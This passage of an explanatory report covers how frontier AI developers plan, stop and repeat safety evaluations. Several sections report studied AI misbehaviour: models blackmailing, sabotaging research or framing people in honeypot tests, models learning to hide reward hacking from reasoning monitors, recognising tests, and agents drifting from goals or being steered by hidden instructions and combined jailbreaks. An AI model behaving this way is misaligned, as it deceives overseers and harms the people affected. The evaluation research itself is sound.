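| Value of information | 16.5 | 46.5 | 65.8 |
| Computing and expert time | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Delay while it runs | 0.5 | 10 | 50 |
| Expected damage | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total cost | 1 | 15 | 53 |
| **Value per dollar of cost** | **16.5** | **3.1** | **1.2** |
| Value minus cost | 15.5 | 31.5 | 12.8 |

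The quick test gives by far the most value per dollar, and the human trial gives the least, although it is the most accurate. But if the developer can run only one evaluation, it should choose the agent exercise, which has the highest value after subtracting its cost. That choice depends on good containment. If the chance of damage were 20% instead of 2%, the exercise would cost $42 million and rank last on both measures.

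The developer can do even better by starting with the quick test and running the exercise only if the model passes. If the two tests' errors are independent, this plan is worth $43.5 million after costs. If the quick test flags the model, the exercise is worth nothing, because the developer would not release the model even if it passed the exercise. If the model passes the quick test, the exercise is worth $48.9 million, well above its $15 million cost. But if the exercise merely repeated the quick test's result four times in five, it would be worth only $9.8 million after a pass, and the developer should skip it.

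## When has a single evaluation run long enough?

Each evaluation in the last example had a fixed length. In practice, an evaluation usually consists of many small trials, such as questions or attempted jailbreaks, and a developer that monitors the results can often stop early. But a developer that stops as soon as it likes the results can easily mislead itself, so it needs a stopping rule that accounts for this.

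### Wald's test

Suppose a developer would accept a safeguard that fails against 1% of attacks but not one that fails against 5%. It wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting the good safeguard and at most a 5% chance of accepting the bad one. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test tracks how many times more likely the results so far are if the failure rate is 5% than if it is 1%. The ratio starts at 1, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5, while each clean trial multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The developer stops testing and rejects the safeguard if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, or stops and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

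With no failures, the ratio first falls below 1/19 after 72 trials. One failure cancels out about 39 clean trials, so a safeguard that fails once needs 112 trials to pass. A bad safeguard can be rejected much sooner, since two failures in the first eight trials are enough.

A fixed-length test would need 181 trials to meet both error limits, accepting the safeguard if it failed no more than four times. Wald's test takes about 110 trials on average if the true failure rate is 1%, and about 80 if it is 5%. It tends to take longest when the true rate is near 2.5%, because the evidence from failures and clean trials then roughly cancels out. Some runs go well past 181 trials.

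Passing the test shows that a 1% failure rate explains the data much better than a 5% rate does, but it does not prove that the rate is 1% or lower. A safeguard that failed 4% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting through 72 trials without a failure. If 1% and 5% were the only possible rates, and the developer had been 85% sure of the lower one beforehand, it would now be 99.1% sure.

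### Why frequent checking causes errors

A developer might instead run an ordinary significance test after each batch of trials and stop at the first significant result. An ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the tester looks once, but each further look adds a chance of error. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), a tester tossed a fair coin 200 times and checked the results after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. The tester wrongly concluded that the coin was unfair in 16.5% of the runs. If the tester kept checking forever, a false alarm would be certain. A developer that keeps testing until its model looks safe can likewise reach a false result, and wrongly concluding that a model is safe is more dangerous than a false alarm.

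One remedy is to set a stricter significance threshold at each look. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction that Stuart Pocock devised for clinical trials in the 1970s. With five equally spaced looks, the threshold at each must be about 1.6% to keep the overall error rate at 5%. The tester must choose the number of looks in advance.

Anytime-valid methods remove that restriction. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains them in terms of betting. Suppose a developer wants to show that a failure rate is below 5%. It starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the rate is 5% or higher, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 5%. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. A developer that reaches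 $20 can therefore reject the claim with an error rate of at most 5%, however often it has checked the results. Statisticians call this running total an e-process. In the coin simulation, an e-process gave a false alarm in 3.1% of runs.

The length of the test depends on how the developer bets. If it stakes everything on each trial being clean, it reaches $20 after 59 clean trials, but a single failure loses it all its money. If it bets as though the failure rate were 1%, it needs 73 clean trials, but loses only four-fifths of its money when a trial fails. If it spreads its bets evenly over all rates from 0% to 5%, it needs 88 clean trials.

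An ordinary fixed-length test would also need 59 clean trials, so the boldest strategy allows early looks without requiring more trials. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) proves more generally that for any valid test with a fixed number of observations, some anytime-valid test matches it once all the observations are in.

Wald's ratio is also the running total of a bet against the 1% rate. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), Wald's tester chooses the stopping rule beforehand, while an anytime-valid test allows unplanned stops. An anytime-valid test therefore suits release testing, where a deadline or a security incident may end an evaluation early.

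The same idea can produce an interval for a model's score that remains valid after every question. Hsu and Shekhar (2026, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*) keep such an interval valid while using earlier models' answers to help choose the next questions. *CELEUS* (2026) also accounts for a benchmark's questions being only a sample of those the tester could have asked.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

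In August 2026, AISI published optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation once the score is precise enough (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). After each batch of trials, the tool calculates a range that should contain the model's true success rate with 97% probability. It stops when that range is narrower than a set width, such as five percentage points. A backup rule can also end the run if the range is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking.

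Evaluators often ask an AI model the same question several times because its answers vary. Optstop uses a hierarchical model, which gives each question its own success rate and assumes that these rates cluster around an average for the task. If the AI model answers one question correctly on both attempts but gets only 40% of the others right, optstop estimates its success rate on that question at well below 100%. Optstop can stop repeating a question once the answers are consistent, and it ends the whole task once it has a precise estimate of the average.

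Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, pairing each of three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each evaluation had about 200 questions, asked ten times apiece. Pilditch ran all 2,000 or so trials and recorded where optstop would have stopped.

| Scoring | Trials saved | Average saving | Average change in score (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 59–84% | 73.3% | 0.006 |
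| Ordered grades, such as 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 75.0% | 0.001 |
| Continuous scores | 93–97% | 95.1% | 0.011 |

Across all nine settings, optstop saved 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the score by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. However, fixed-length runs cut to the same number of trials would have been about as accurate, so most of the saving came from the original plan being much longer than necessary. Optstop's advantage is that developers can use it to find this out during the run, without knowing beforehand how many trials they need.

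If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 200 attempts, a short run will probably contain only failures, and the estimate will look precise. When estimated performance is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the limit, so a five-point limit works like a one-point limit.

None of the nine settings triggered this extra caution, because even the weakest model scored about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%, setting it to begin below 10% instead of the current default of 1%. Without the extra caution, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, optstop ran for 910 trials and gave a much closer estimate of 0.8%. At the default setting, optstop might have stopped just as early as it did without the caution if it compares that kind of estimate with the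 threshold, because 2.7% is above 1%.

A developer also should not treat the ranges as guarantees. Because optstop updates a prior by Bayes' rule, checking the results often doesn't invalidate them, as it would in an ordinary significance test. But the ranges still depend on how well its statistical model fits the data. In one simulation, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Stopping early will also make the AI model look better than it is if the easy questions come first. Shuffling the questions guards against this, but the developer has to turn it on.

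### Precise enough, or decided?

A precise estimate may still leave a decision open. Suppose a developer will release a model only if a safeguard fails against less than 10% of attacks, and stops testing once the range for the failure rate is at most five points wide. If the range is 8% to 12%, the developer stops, even though the rate could be on either side of the limit. With a range of 20% to 40%, testing continues even though the rate is clearly above the limit.

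A decision rule stops the evaluation when the whole range is above or below the limit. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to the rate at which a model's answers break a requirement. Arviv and colleagues treat precision and crossing a threshold as separate reasons to stop. Using results from 206 models that answer questions about images, they needed 50% of the available questions to measure every model's score to within two points. When they also dropped any model as soon as it was clearly below 60 points, they removed 86 models early and needed only 30% of the questions.

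Decision rules save little when a model is close to the limit. With a limit of 10%, it takes very roughly 60 trials to show that a true failure rate of 20% is too high, 1,000 for 12%, and almost 4,000 for 11%. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on benchmark compression (estimating a full benchmark result from a partial run). Clear cases finish early, but telling two closely matched models apart can take almost the whole benchmark. They conclude that no single level of compression is safe for every benchmark.

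The developer doesn't always need to run those 4,000 trials. If the limit is where release breaks even, releasing a model just above it is only slightly worse than withholding it, so a mistake there matters little. Wald's test therefore lets the developer choose two rates, here 1% and 5%, and accept that the test may go either way for rates in between. In a full plan, the developer would stop when the next batch of trials costs more than the expected gain from a better decision, whereas a precision rule ignores both amounts.

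### Choosing between versions

GittinsEval, published in September 2026, accounts for the cost of testing. It selects the best-performing configuration from a list but does not determine whether that configuration is safe. A configuration is a combination such as a model, a prompt and a temperature setting, which controls how much the answers vary.

Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, give each configuration an index, named after the statistician John Gittins. The index is how good the best alternative would have to be before further testing of this configuration stopped being worthwhile. Suppose configuration A has an expected score of 70, and one more test, costing the equivalent of one point, will reveal whether its true score is 60 or 80. The two are equally likely. If the best alternative scores 78, testing A gives an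 average of (80 + 78)/2 − 1 = 78, the same as not testing it, so A's index is 78. Configuration B has an expected score of 74, and the same kind of test will show whether it is really 72 or 76. Its index is only 74. GittinsEval would test A first, even though B currently looks better, because A has more room to surprise. (These figures are invented.)

The program tests the configuration with the highest index, updates that index and repeats. It stops when the configuration with the highest index has already completed the whole benchmark. On mathematics, reasoning, instruction-following and general-knowledge benchmarks, it typically stopped after 1% to 10% of the cost of testing every configuration in full. The program can also recommend a configuration earlier. After 1% to 2% of the full cost, its choice was often almost as good as the best one.

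Xie and colleagues prove that the exact version of the stopping rule is optimal if the developer must fully test a configuration before choosing it and the scores follow their simplified statistical model. The proof doesn't cover early recommendations. They also used these benchmarks to help set how heavily the program weighs cost against quality, so a developer may find the right balance harder to judge on a new benchmark.

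A developer could use such a method to choose among 100 versions of a safety classifier. It should then test the winner again on new attacks, because the highest of 100 scores is probably due partly to luck.

### When the tester looks for trouble

All these rules estimate an average or compare averages. Red-teamers instead search for weak points and choose each attempt based on what they just learned. Because they deliberately pick hard cases, their results can't be used to fairly estimate the overall failure rate.

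Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, published in May, worked out what such a search can establish. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs, making up at least a set share of the total (5% in their experiments), on which the system's average score falls below a threshold. An audit then tests two opposing hypotheses:

- The model's hypothesis is that it has no failure mode.
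- The auditor's hypothesis is that their search will find a failure mode within a budget of *m* trials and stay on it from then on.

The auditor bets against the model's hypothesis from the start and chooses which group to test next. If the winnings reach $20, the auditor can report a failure mode with an error rate of at most 5%. From trial *m* onwards, the auditor also bets against their own hypothesis. If the winnings from this second bet reach $20 first, the system passes.

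A bad result can end the audit at any time, but the model can't pass before trial *m*, the last one in the budget. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do better than chance at awarding an earlier pass, because the auditor might still find something in the remaining trials. A developer that has planned 200 trials can't reasonably pass the model after 50 without a bad result.

A pass shows only that this auditor's search found no problem. It becomes evidence that the system has no failure modes if the auditor's method would eventually find any that existed, and even then the proof applies only as the budget grows without limit.

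The experiments show that an evaluation's length and result both depend on the auditor. In one, Zhou and colleagues simulated an AI system that did worse on chemistry than on other sciences. An auditor who already knew the weak spot needed only 15 to 25 trials to expose it. An adaptive auditor, which learned where to look as it went, did better than auditors with fixed sampling plans, who often passed the faulty system. When the system had no failure mode, the adaptive auditors took longer to pass it, because they were better at finding its weaker areas.

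Another experiment audited a system that extracted information from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. The overall average would have passed the 83% threshold, but the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

For a frontier model, the 5% minimum is a serious limitation. A jailbreak that works only on an odd kind of request that makes up one in 10,000 inputs would not count as a failure mode. The auditor could lower the minimum, but would then need a much larger budget.

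### Failures too rare to see

If a model fails each trial with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a run with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 clean trials, and the developer needs about 3 million clean trials to lower it to one in a million. At that rate, a model that receives 10 million requests a day would still fail about ten times a day.

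The cost depends on what each trial involves. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) puts the cost of generating and automatically grading 11,250 short answers from a small model at about 95 cents. The table compares this with two costs from the previous section: $1.19 for a software repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on a simulated company network.

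| Upper bound on failure rate | Clean trials needed | Short answers | Software repairs | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $0.03 | $360 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $0.25 | $3,600 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $25 | $360,000 | $50 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $250 | $3.6 million | $500 million |

For short answers, grading errors may be a bigger obstacle than the price. Broadwater checked 100 of the automatic grades by hand, but even if all 100 were correct, the error rate could still be 3%. Missing 3% of failures would do little harm, but wrongly flagging 3% of safe answers would produce 90,000 false alarms in 3 million trials. Optstop doesn't help at this scale either, because its standard model for right-or-wrong answers sets a minimum of 0.25% for each question's success rate.

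A developer can find rare failures with fewer trials if it knows where to look. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that a small share of inputs caused most of the failures in the models it tested. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 trials overall, and 90% of its failures come from 1% of inputs. Within that 1%, it fails about once in 1,100 trials. Testing there would reveal the problem about 90 times faster, and the developer could then weight the result by how common those inputs are. But it would still need many trials on other inputs to show that no other cluster of failures exists.

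Repeated sampling, or asking the same question many times, reveals intermittent failures. If a model answers a prompt harmfully 5% of the time, three attempts will all be clean 86% of the time, but 100 attempts will all be clean less than 1% of the time. Broadwater tested several models on 90 safety prompts, running each prompt three times in a shallow test and 100 times in a deeper one. Two small models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 on the shallow test. In the deeper test they failed 19.5% and 7.8% of the time, counting harmful answers, unclear refusals and gibberish as failures.

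The extra repetition can't explain the whole gap, because asking each prompt more often makes the average more precise but shouldn't systematically raise or lower it. Even allowing for the half marks that unclear refusals earned on the shallow test, the failure rates in the deeper test imply shallow scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. Some other difference, perhaps in the grading, probably made the shallow scores too high. The failure rates fall to 5.4% and 1.3% if only harmful answers count as failures.

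Broadwater treats each answer as an independent trial but acknowledges that this is an approximation. The approximation matters a great deal for the 3/n bound. If a model answered all 90 prompts safely 100 times each, treating the 9,000 answers as independent would put the failure rate below one in 3,000. But if each prompt either always or never causes a failure, the developer has run only 90 independent trials, and up to 3.3% of similar prompts could still be unsafe. Once the answers to a prompt have stabilized, which took about 20 to 50 attempts in Broadwater's tests, the developer will usually learn more from a new prompt than from repeating the old one.

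## What does a fix do to the results already collected?

The stopping rules in the previous section assume that the model stays the same during testing. A fix changes the model, so the developer must decide which earlier results still count. Under Xu's rule for engineered systems, a new amplifier voids the tests linked directly to it, while the antenna's results still count. Nobody can list the affected tests this way for a retrained language model, because training adjusts numbers throughout the network, and each may affect many behaviours.

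Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a helpful side effect of this kind while training a Claude model to handle harmful requests in ordinary chats. When they added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to those chats, the model improved faster on tests in which it acted by itself, although it never needed the tools in training. A fix could also have an unexpected harmful side effect.

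The effect of a fix also depends on the model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how the models should behave. Two models trained on documents about different specifications could then end up with different values after identical alignment training. A developer therefore can't assume that retraining that worked on its last model will work on the next.

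### Fixes inside and outside the model

Filters, access limits and monitoring leave the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged, so more of the earlier evidence still applies. For example, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so a test of what that model can do without safeguards should hold for both. The table gives a rough guide, inferred from how each fix works.

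| Change | Earlier results that should stand | Results to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| New filter | The model's abilities, and its behaviour without the filter | Jailbreak tests, and the share of harmless requests blocked |
| Narrower access | Results on the model and its filters | Estimates of who will use the model, and for what |
| New monitoring | Results on the model and its filters | How many incidents the monitor catches, and how fast staff respond |
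| Retraining | None with certainty | Tests of the original fault, of other faults and of the safeguards |

A filter leaves the dangerous ability in the model, so it gives no protection if someone steals the weights or staff use an unfiltered copy. A company that publishes its weights can't rely on a filter at all.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a study of a training method meant to confine dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful applications, to modules that a developer can switch off. If the developer could show that little of this knowledge had leaked into the rest of the model, it could concentrate its retests on the subjects those modules cover.

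### Retraining a flagged model

In the earlier example with a release threshold of 90.9%, the evaluation flagged 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A flag lowered the probability that the model was safe from 85% to 41.5%.

Suppose that retraining repairs 70% of unsafe models and spoils none of the safe ones. (This figure is invented too.) The probability rises to

0.415 + 0.7 × 0.585 = 0.824

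This is still below the threshold, so the developer has to test again. If the evaluation works as well on the retrained model as it did before, there is a 74.2% chance that the model is safe and passes, and a 3.5% chance that it is unsafe and passes. A pass therefore raises the probability of safety to 95.5%. Together, retraining and retesting are worth about $39 million before subtracting their costs.

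Neither step is worth anything without the other. Retraining alone leaves the model at 82.4%, and a retest alone could raise it only to 76%. The developer should therefore compare the $39 million with the combined cost of retraining and retesting.

If retraining repaired fewer than 47% of unsafe models, the probability would stay below the threshold even if the model passed the retest. If it repaired more than 84.5%, the model would reach the threshold without a retest, although a retest might still be worth running.

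### When the fix fits the test

The $39 million figure assumes that unsafe models fail the retest as often as they failed the first test. That may not be true if the developer retrained the model on questions resembling the evaluation. In the worst case, models that are still unsafe have learned to pass 90% of the time, as often as safe ones do. A pass is then no evidence of safety, and the probability that the model is safe stays at 82.4%. Both the retest and the retraining are worth nothing in this case, even though the retraining repaired 70% of unsafe models.

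A developer that didn't notice would believe the model was 95.5% likely to be safe and would release it. The table shows how the result changes as the retest becomes less sensitive.

| Unsafe models that the retest flags | Probability safe after a pass | Average payoff of releasing after a pass ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95.5% | 39.1 |
| 60% | 91.4% | 4.0 |
| 40% | 87.6% | −31.2 |
| 10% | 82.4% | −83.9 |

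The retest loses all its value once its sensitivity falls below about 58%. The developer will seldom know its exact sensitivity, but if there is a one-in-three chance that the retraining has completely spoiled the test, a pass can no longer justify release.

A held-out evaluation, which the developer has kept out of training, avoids this problem. If it had the original error rates, the retest would again be worth $39 million. Even a held-out test with a sensitivity of only 60% would be worth more than a test that was more accurate before the retraining spoiled it.

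### What happened when Anthropic trained on its test

Kutasov and colleagues observed this problem in a real model. They used three honeypots that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

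By the honeypot score, the fix had worked very well. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. A planner who read the fall from 22% to 3% as a repair rate would get 86%, just enough in the example above to release the model without a retest. (A model's rate of misbehaviour is not the same as the share of unsafe models repaired, but a developer could easily treat it that way.)

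The researchers had more success with training data that looked quite different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Training on three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data produced the same honeypot score as training on 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots, and the resulting model did better on a separate assessment. The honeypot score was also more informative, because the model had not practised on anything like the honeypots.

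Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitation honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models also differed in other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, where the test covers most of the problem. They regard their honeypots as a sample of a much broader problem, so training on them would probably remove the symptom without fixing the cause.

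Small details of a fix can also change its effect. When preparing the advice data, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the company's written principles. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. A developer therefore needs to measure the repair rate of the exact fix it plans to use.

### Training against the warning signs

A developer can also spoil the signals it uses to monitor a model by training on them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of cheating. *The Most Forbidden Technique* argues that developers may train on a model's final output but should never train on the method they use to detect misbehaviour. It draws on OpenAI research in which models given enough of this training learned to hide their intentions when writing out their reasoning.

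Google measured a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalized the model's written reasoning for reward hacking (exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task properly). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

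If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning them would have caught 89 at the start and 80 by the end, so its count would have fallen by about a tenth while the number of hacks grew by about a quarter.

In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The runs were small, and the effect could be quite different in size in a production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

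Developers may break the rule without knowing it. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the system that scored it during training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such exposure makes clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour, though it doesn't prove that the models learned to hide anything. A planner should check the training records before estimating how sensitive a monitor is.

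### Removing dangerous training data

A developer can instead remove training data that would teach a model a dangerous skill. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

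Because Moonshot did not train the model to fail the test, the lower score is more likely to reflect a real loss of ability. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so removing the data prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The rest may have come from training in related skills such as coding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training across hundreds of domains.

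A release rule with a limit of, say, 50% would have led to the same decision with or without the fix. Moonshot also had few other options, because people who download the weights can run the model without the company's filters and can retrain it on the missing material. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised Moonshot's frankness about the fix but pointed out that outsiders couldn't check the company's figures until it published the weights.

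The case also shows how quickly retraining can make outside evidence obsolete. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Three months later, the retrained version scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's test, even after the fix, so anyone who relied on the July assessment would have badly underestimated it.

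### Repeating until a pass

A developer can get a misleading pass without ever training on its test. Suppose that it retrains a flagged model, tests it again, and continues until the model passes. If the fixes do nothing and the results are independent, an unsafe model passes each time with probability 20%. The probability that it passes at least once in five tries is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

The table shows what happens in the example if the developer releases the model the first time it passes. The probability of safety is the average over all the models the developer would release.

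| Tries allowed | Unsafe models that pass | Probability safe at release | Average value of the plan ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 96.2% | 46.5 |
| 2 | 36% | 94.0% | 30.2 |
| 3 | 49% | 92.1% | 11.7 |
| 4 | 59% | 90.6% | −3.6 |
| 5 | 67% | 89.4% | −15.8 |

With four or more tries, the developer would do better to withhold the model without testing it. If an individual model fails four times and then passes, and the fixes did nothing, the probability that it is safe is only 0.6%. A developer that reported only the final pass would hide almost all the evidence against the model.

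Fixes usually have some effect, so repeating the cycle can be reasonable. But a failed retest is evidence about the fix as well as the model. Suppose the developer starts out 80% sure that its retraining method works, meaning that it repairs 70% of unsafe models, and sees a 20% chance that it repairs none. After a flag and one round of retraining, a pass would raise the probability that the model is safe to 92.8%, so the first retest is worth considering. If the retest raises another flag, the developer should be only 64% sure that the method works. A second round of the same retraining would bring the probability that the model is safe to 55%, and a pass after that would raise it only to 84%, so the developer should look for a different fix.

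If the developer had been certain of the 70% repair rate, a pass after the second round would have brought the model to 95%. Overconfidence in a fix can therefore keep the cycle going too long. Developers can avoid this more easily if they record every attempt and set a limit on the number of tries in advance.

### Keeping some tests in reserve

Questions reserved for a held-out evaluation can't help the developer find and fix faults. If a developer has run 300 trials without a failure but used 200 of them during development, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% based on the 100 held-out trials alone, instead of 1% based on all 300.

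The held-out tests also become less reliable as the developer reuses them to choose between fixes. If it tries ten fixes and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that fix needs a fresh test, just as the best of 100 classifiers did. Kutasov and colleagues say it has become standard at Anthropic to look for fixes that also improve a held-out evaluation. The company then applies those fixes in a large training run and checks for both the expected improvement and unexpected effects.

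Another option is a test that creates new scenarios each time. The *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025), which assessed Claude Opus 4, discusses one. Anthropic had used its automated auditing tool to make a few dozen training prompts, and later used the same tool to audit the model. It argued that the audit was still valid because there were so few prompts, they had caused no appreciable change even in the behaviours they targeted, and the tool would keep inventing new cases. This argument is reasonable for a few dozen prompts but would be much weaker for the thousands of imitation honeypots in Kutasov's experiments. Changing the scenarios also makes it harder to compare one version of a model with the next.

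### Checking for new faults

A regression suite is a set of tests that the developer repeats after each change to check that nothing else got worse. In the example, the retrained model was 95.5% likely to be safe after passing its retest. If retraining also had a 5% chance of creating a fault that the evaluation didn't cover, that probability would fall to 90.7%, just below the release threshold. A regression suite that caught 80% of such faults without false alarms would then be worth about $38 million.

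Real test suites raise false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% false alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will wrongly show a decline. The developer can lower the rate for each test to 0.25%, which keeps the overall rate at about 5%, but the tests will miss more small declines. It could also check each alarm with a fixed number of new questions, as long as it counts the original answers along with the new ones.

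Regression suites work best with fast automated tests. Expert red-teaming and human trials are too slow to repeat after every change, so the developer needs a rule for when to run them again.

### When to test everything again

Anthropic's 2025 report included such a rule. Before broad use of a newly fine-tuned model, even inside the company, Anthropic expected to repeat at least part of the alignment audit and capability assessment. For a model built from the same base in a similar way, a lighter check might include the automated audit, the blackmail test, a review of the training data and a test of covert sabotage. Larger changes called for more work, such as when a model had at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its attempts.

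The rule exempted small "patches" that used less than 5% of the original model's fine-tuning compute and that Anthropic did not expect to change the model's alignment. The second condition matters because a small amount of training can have a large effect, as the three million tokens of advice did. Retraining to correct misaligned behaviour would not qualify, however little compute it used, because it is meant to change the model's alignment.

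A planner can replace the 5% limit with a comparison of costs. Suppose that the developer would otherwise release the retrained model, and let *p* be the probability that retraining has introduced a serious fault. If an evaluation tests for that fault, it is worth repeating when

*p* × sensitivity × harm cost − (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate × value of release > cost of the evaluation

The first part is the harm that the developer would avoid by catching the fault. The second is what it would lose by withholding a safe model after a false alarm. With the figures for the three evaluations compared earlier, the break-even points are:

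| Evaluation | Cost ($ million) | Worth repeating if the chance of a new fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| Quick automated test | 1 | 1.8% |
| Agent exercise | 15 | 3.1% |
| Human trial | 53 | 6.4% |

The developer has to estimate *p* separately for each kind of fault. Retraining a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks might easily affect its other refusals, which would justify a quick test. It is less likely to improve the help the model gives novices in a laboratory. The developer could start from records of how often earlier rounds of retraining changed each result.

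These costs should also influence the choice of fix. If one round of retraining meant repeating all three evaluations, they would cost about $58 million even if the developer ran them at the same time. A filter that needed only new safeguard tests could be the better choice even if it was somewhat less effective, provided the developer could keep it in place.

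## What changes when there is no fixed model of the system?

A satellite engineer can take much of a test plan from existing documents. The design lists the parts, records from earlier missions give failure rates, and the wiring shows which faults each test can detect. A frontier developer has the model's weights, but no document explains what each group of weights does, and retraining changes the weights. The planning methods still need the same inputs, so the developer has to estimate them.

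### What the planner takes for granted

| The planner needs | An engineer gets it from | Why it is harder for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A complete set of faults | The design and its parts list | Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do |
| Probability tables | Failure records and expert knowledge | Few earlier models are closely comparable |
| Known dependence between tests | The layout of the system | Two evaluations may share a blind spot that nobody has noticed |
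| A system that does not react to testing | The physics of the parts | The model may recognise a test and behave differently |

A wrong probability distorts the plan, but a missing fault is left out of it entirely. That is why Xu and colleagues' satellite plan lost almost all its value once they added five missing parameters. They could check this because they had built both versions of the problem, whereas an AI developer has no fuller version to compare with.

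### What testers assume about an agent

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them about the system under test. It argues that AI agents, which can keep a memory from one task to the next, weaken all eight. The examples are military, but most of the reasoning applies to any agent.

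Three of the assumptions concern specifiability, meaning that testers can describe in advance what the system might do, what inputs it will receive and which other systems it can reach. Since nobody can test everything, testers sort situations into classes and try one from each. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who put all reassignments in one class might try only the harmless one.

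An agent also finds some of its own inputs, such as web pages and files, and these can contain hidden instructions. Someone can also connect it to a new tool or a second agent. A complete set of faults would have to cover combinations that don't exist yet.

Combining parts can also make the planner's estimate of how faults depend on each other wrong. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time, but an attacker who used them together got unsafe outputs 43% of the time. A planner who treated the models as two independent chances of failure would have predicted less than 6%.

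Three more assumptions are that repeated trials are independent draws from the same process, that results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system, and that the system's objective stays fixed. In a long agent task, each step depends on the one before, so a small early difference can change the whole run. Agents can also drift from their assigned goals under pressure or in long tasks, and testers may find it hard to tell drift from a sensible change of priorities.

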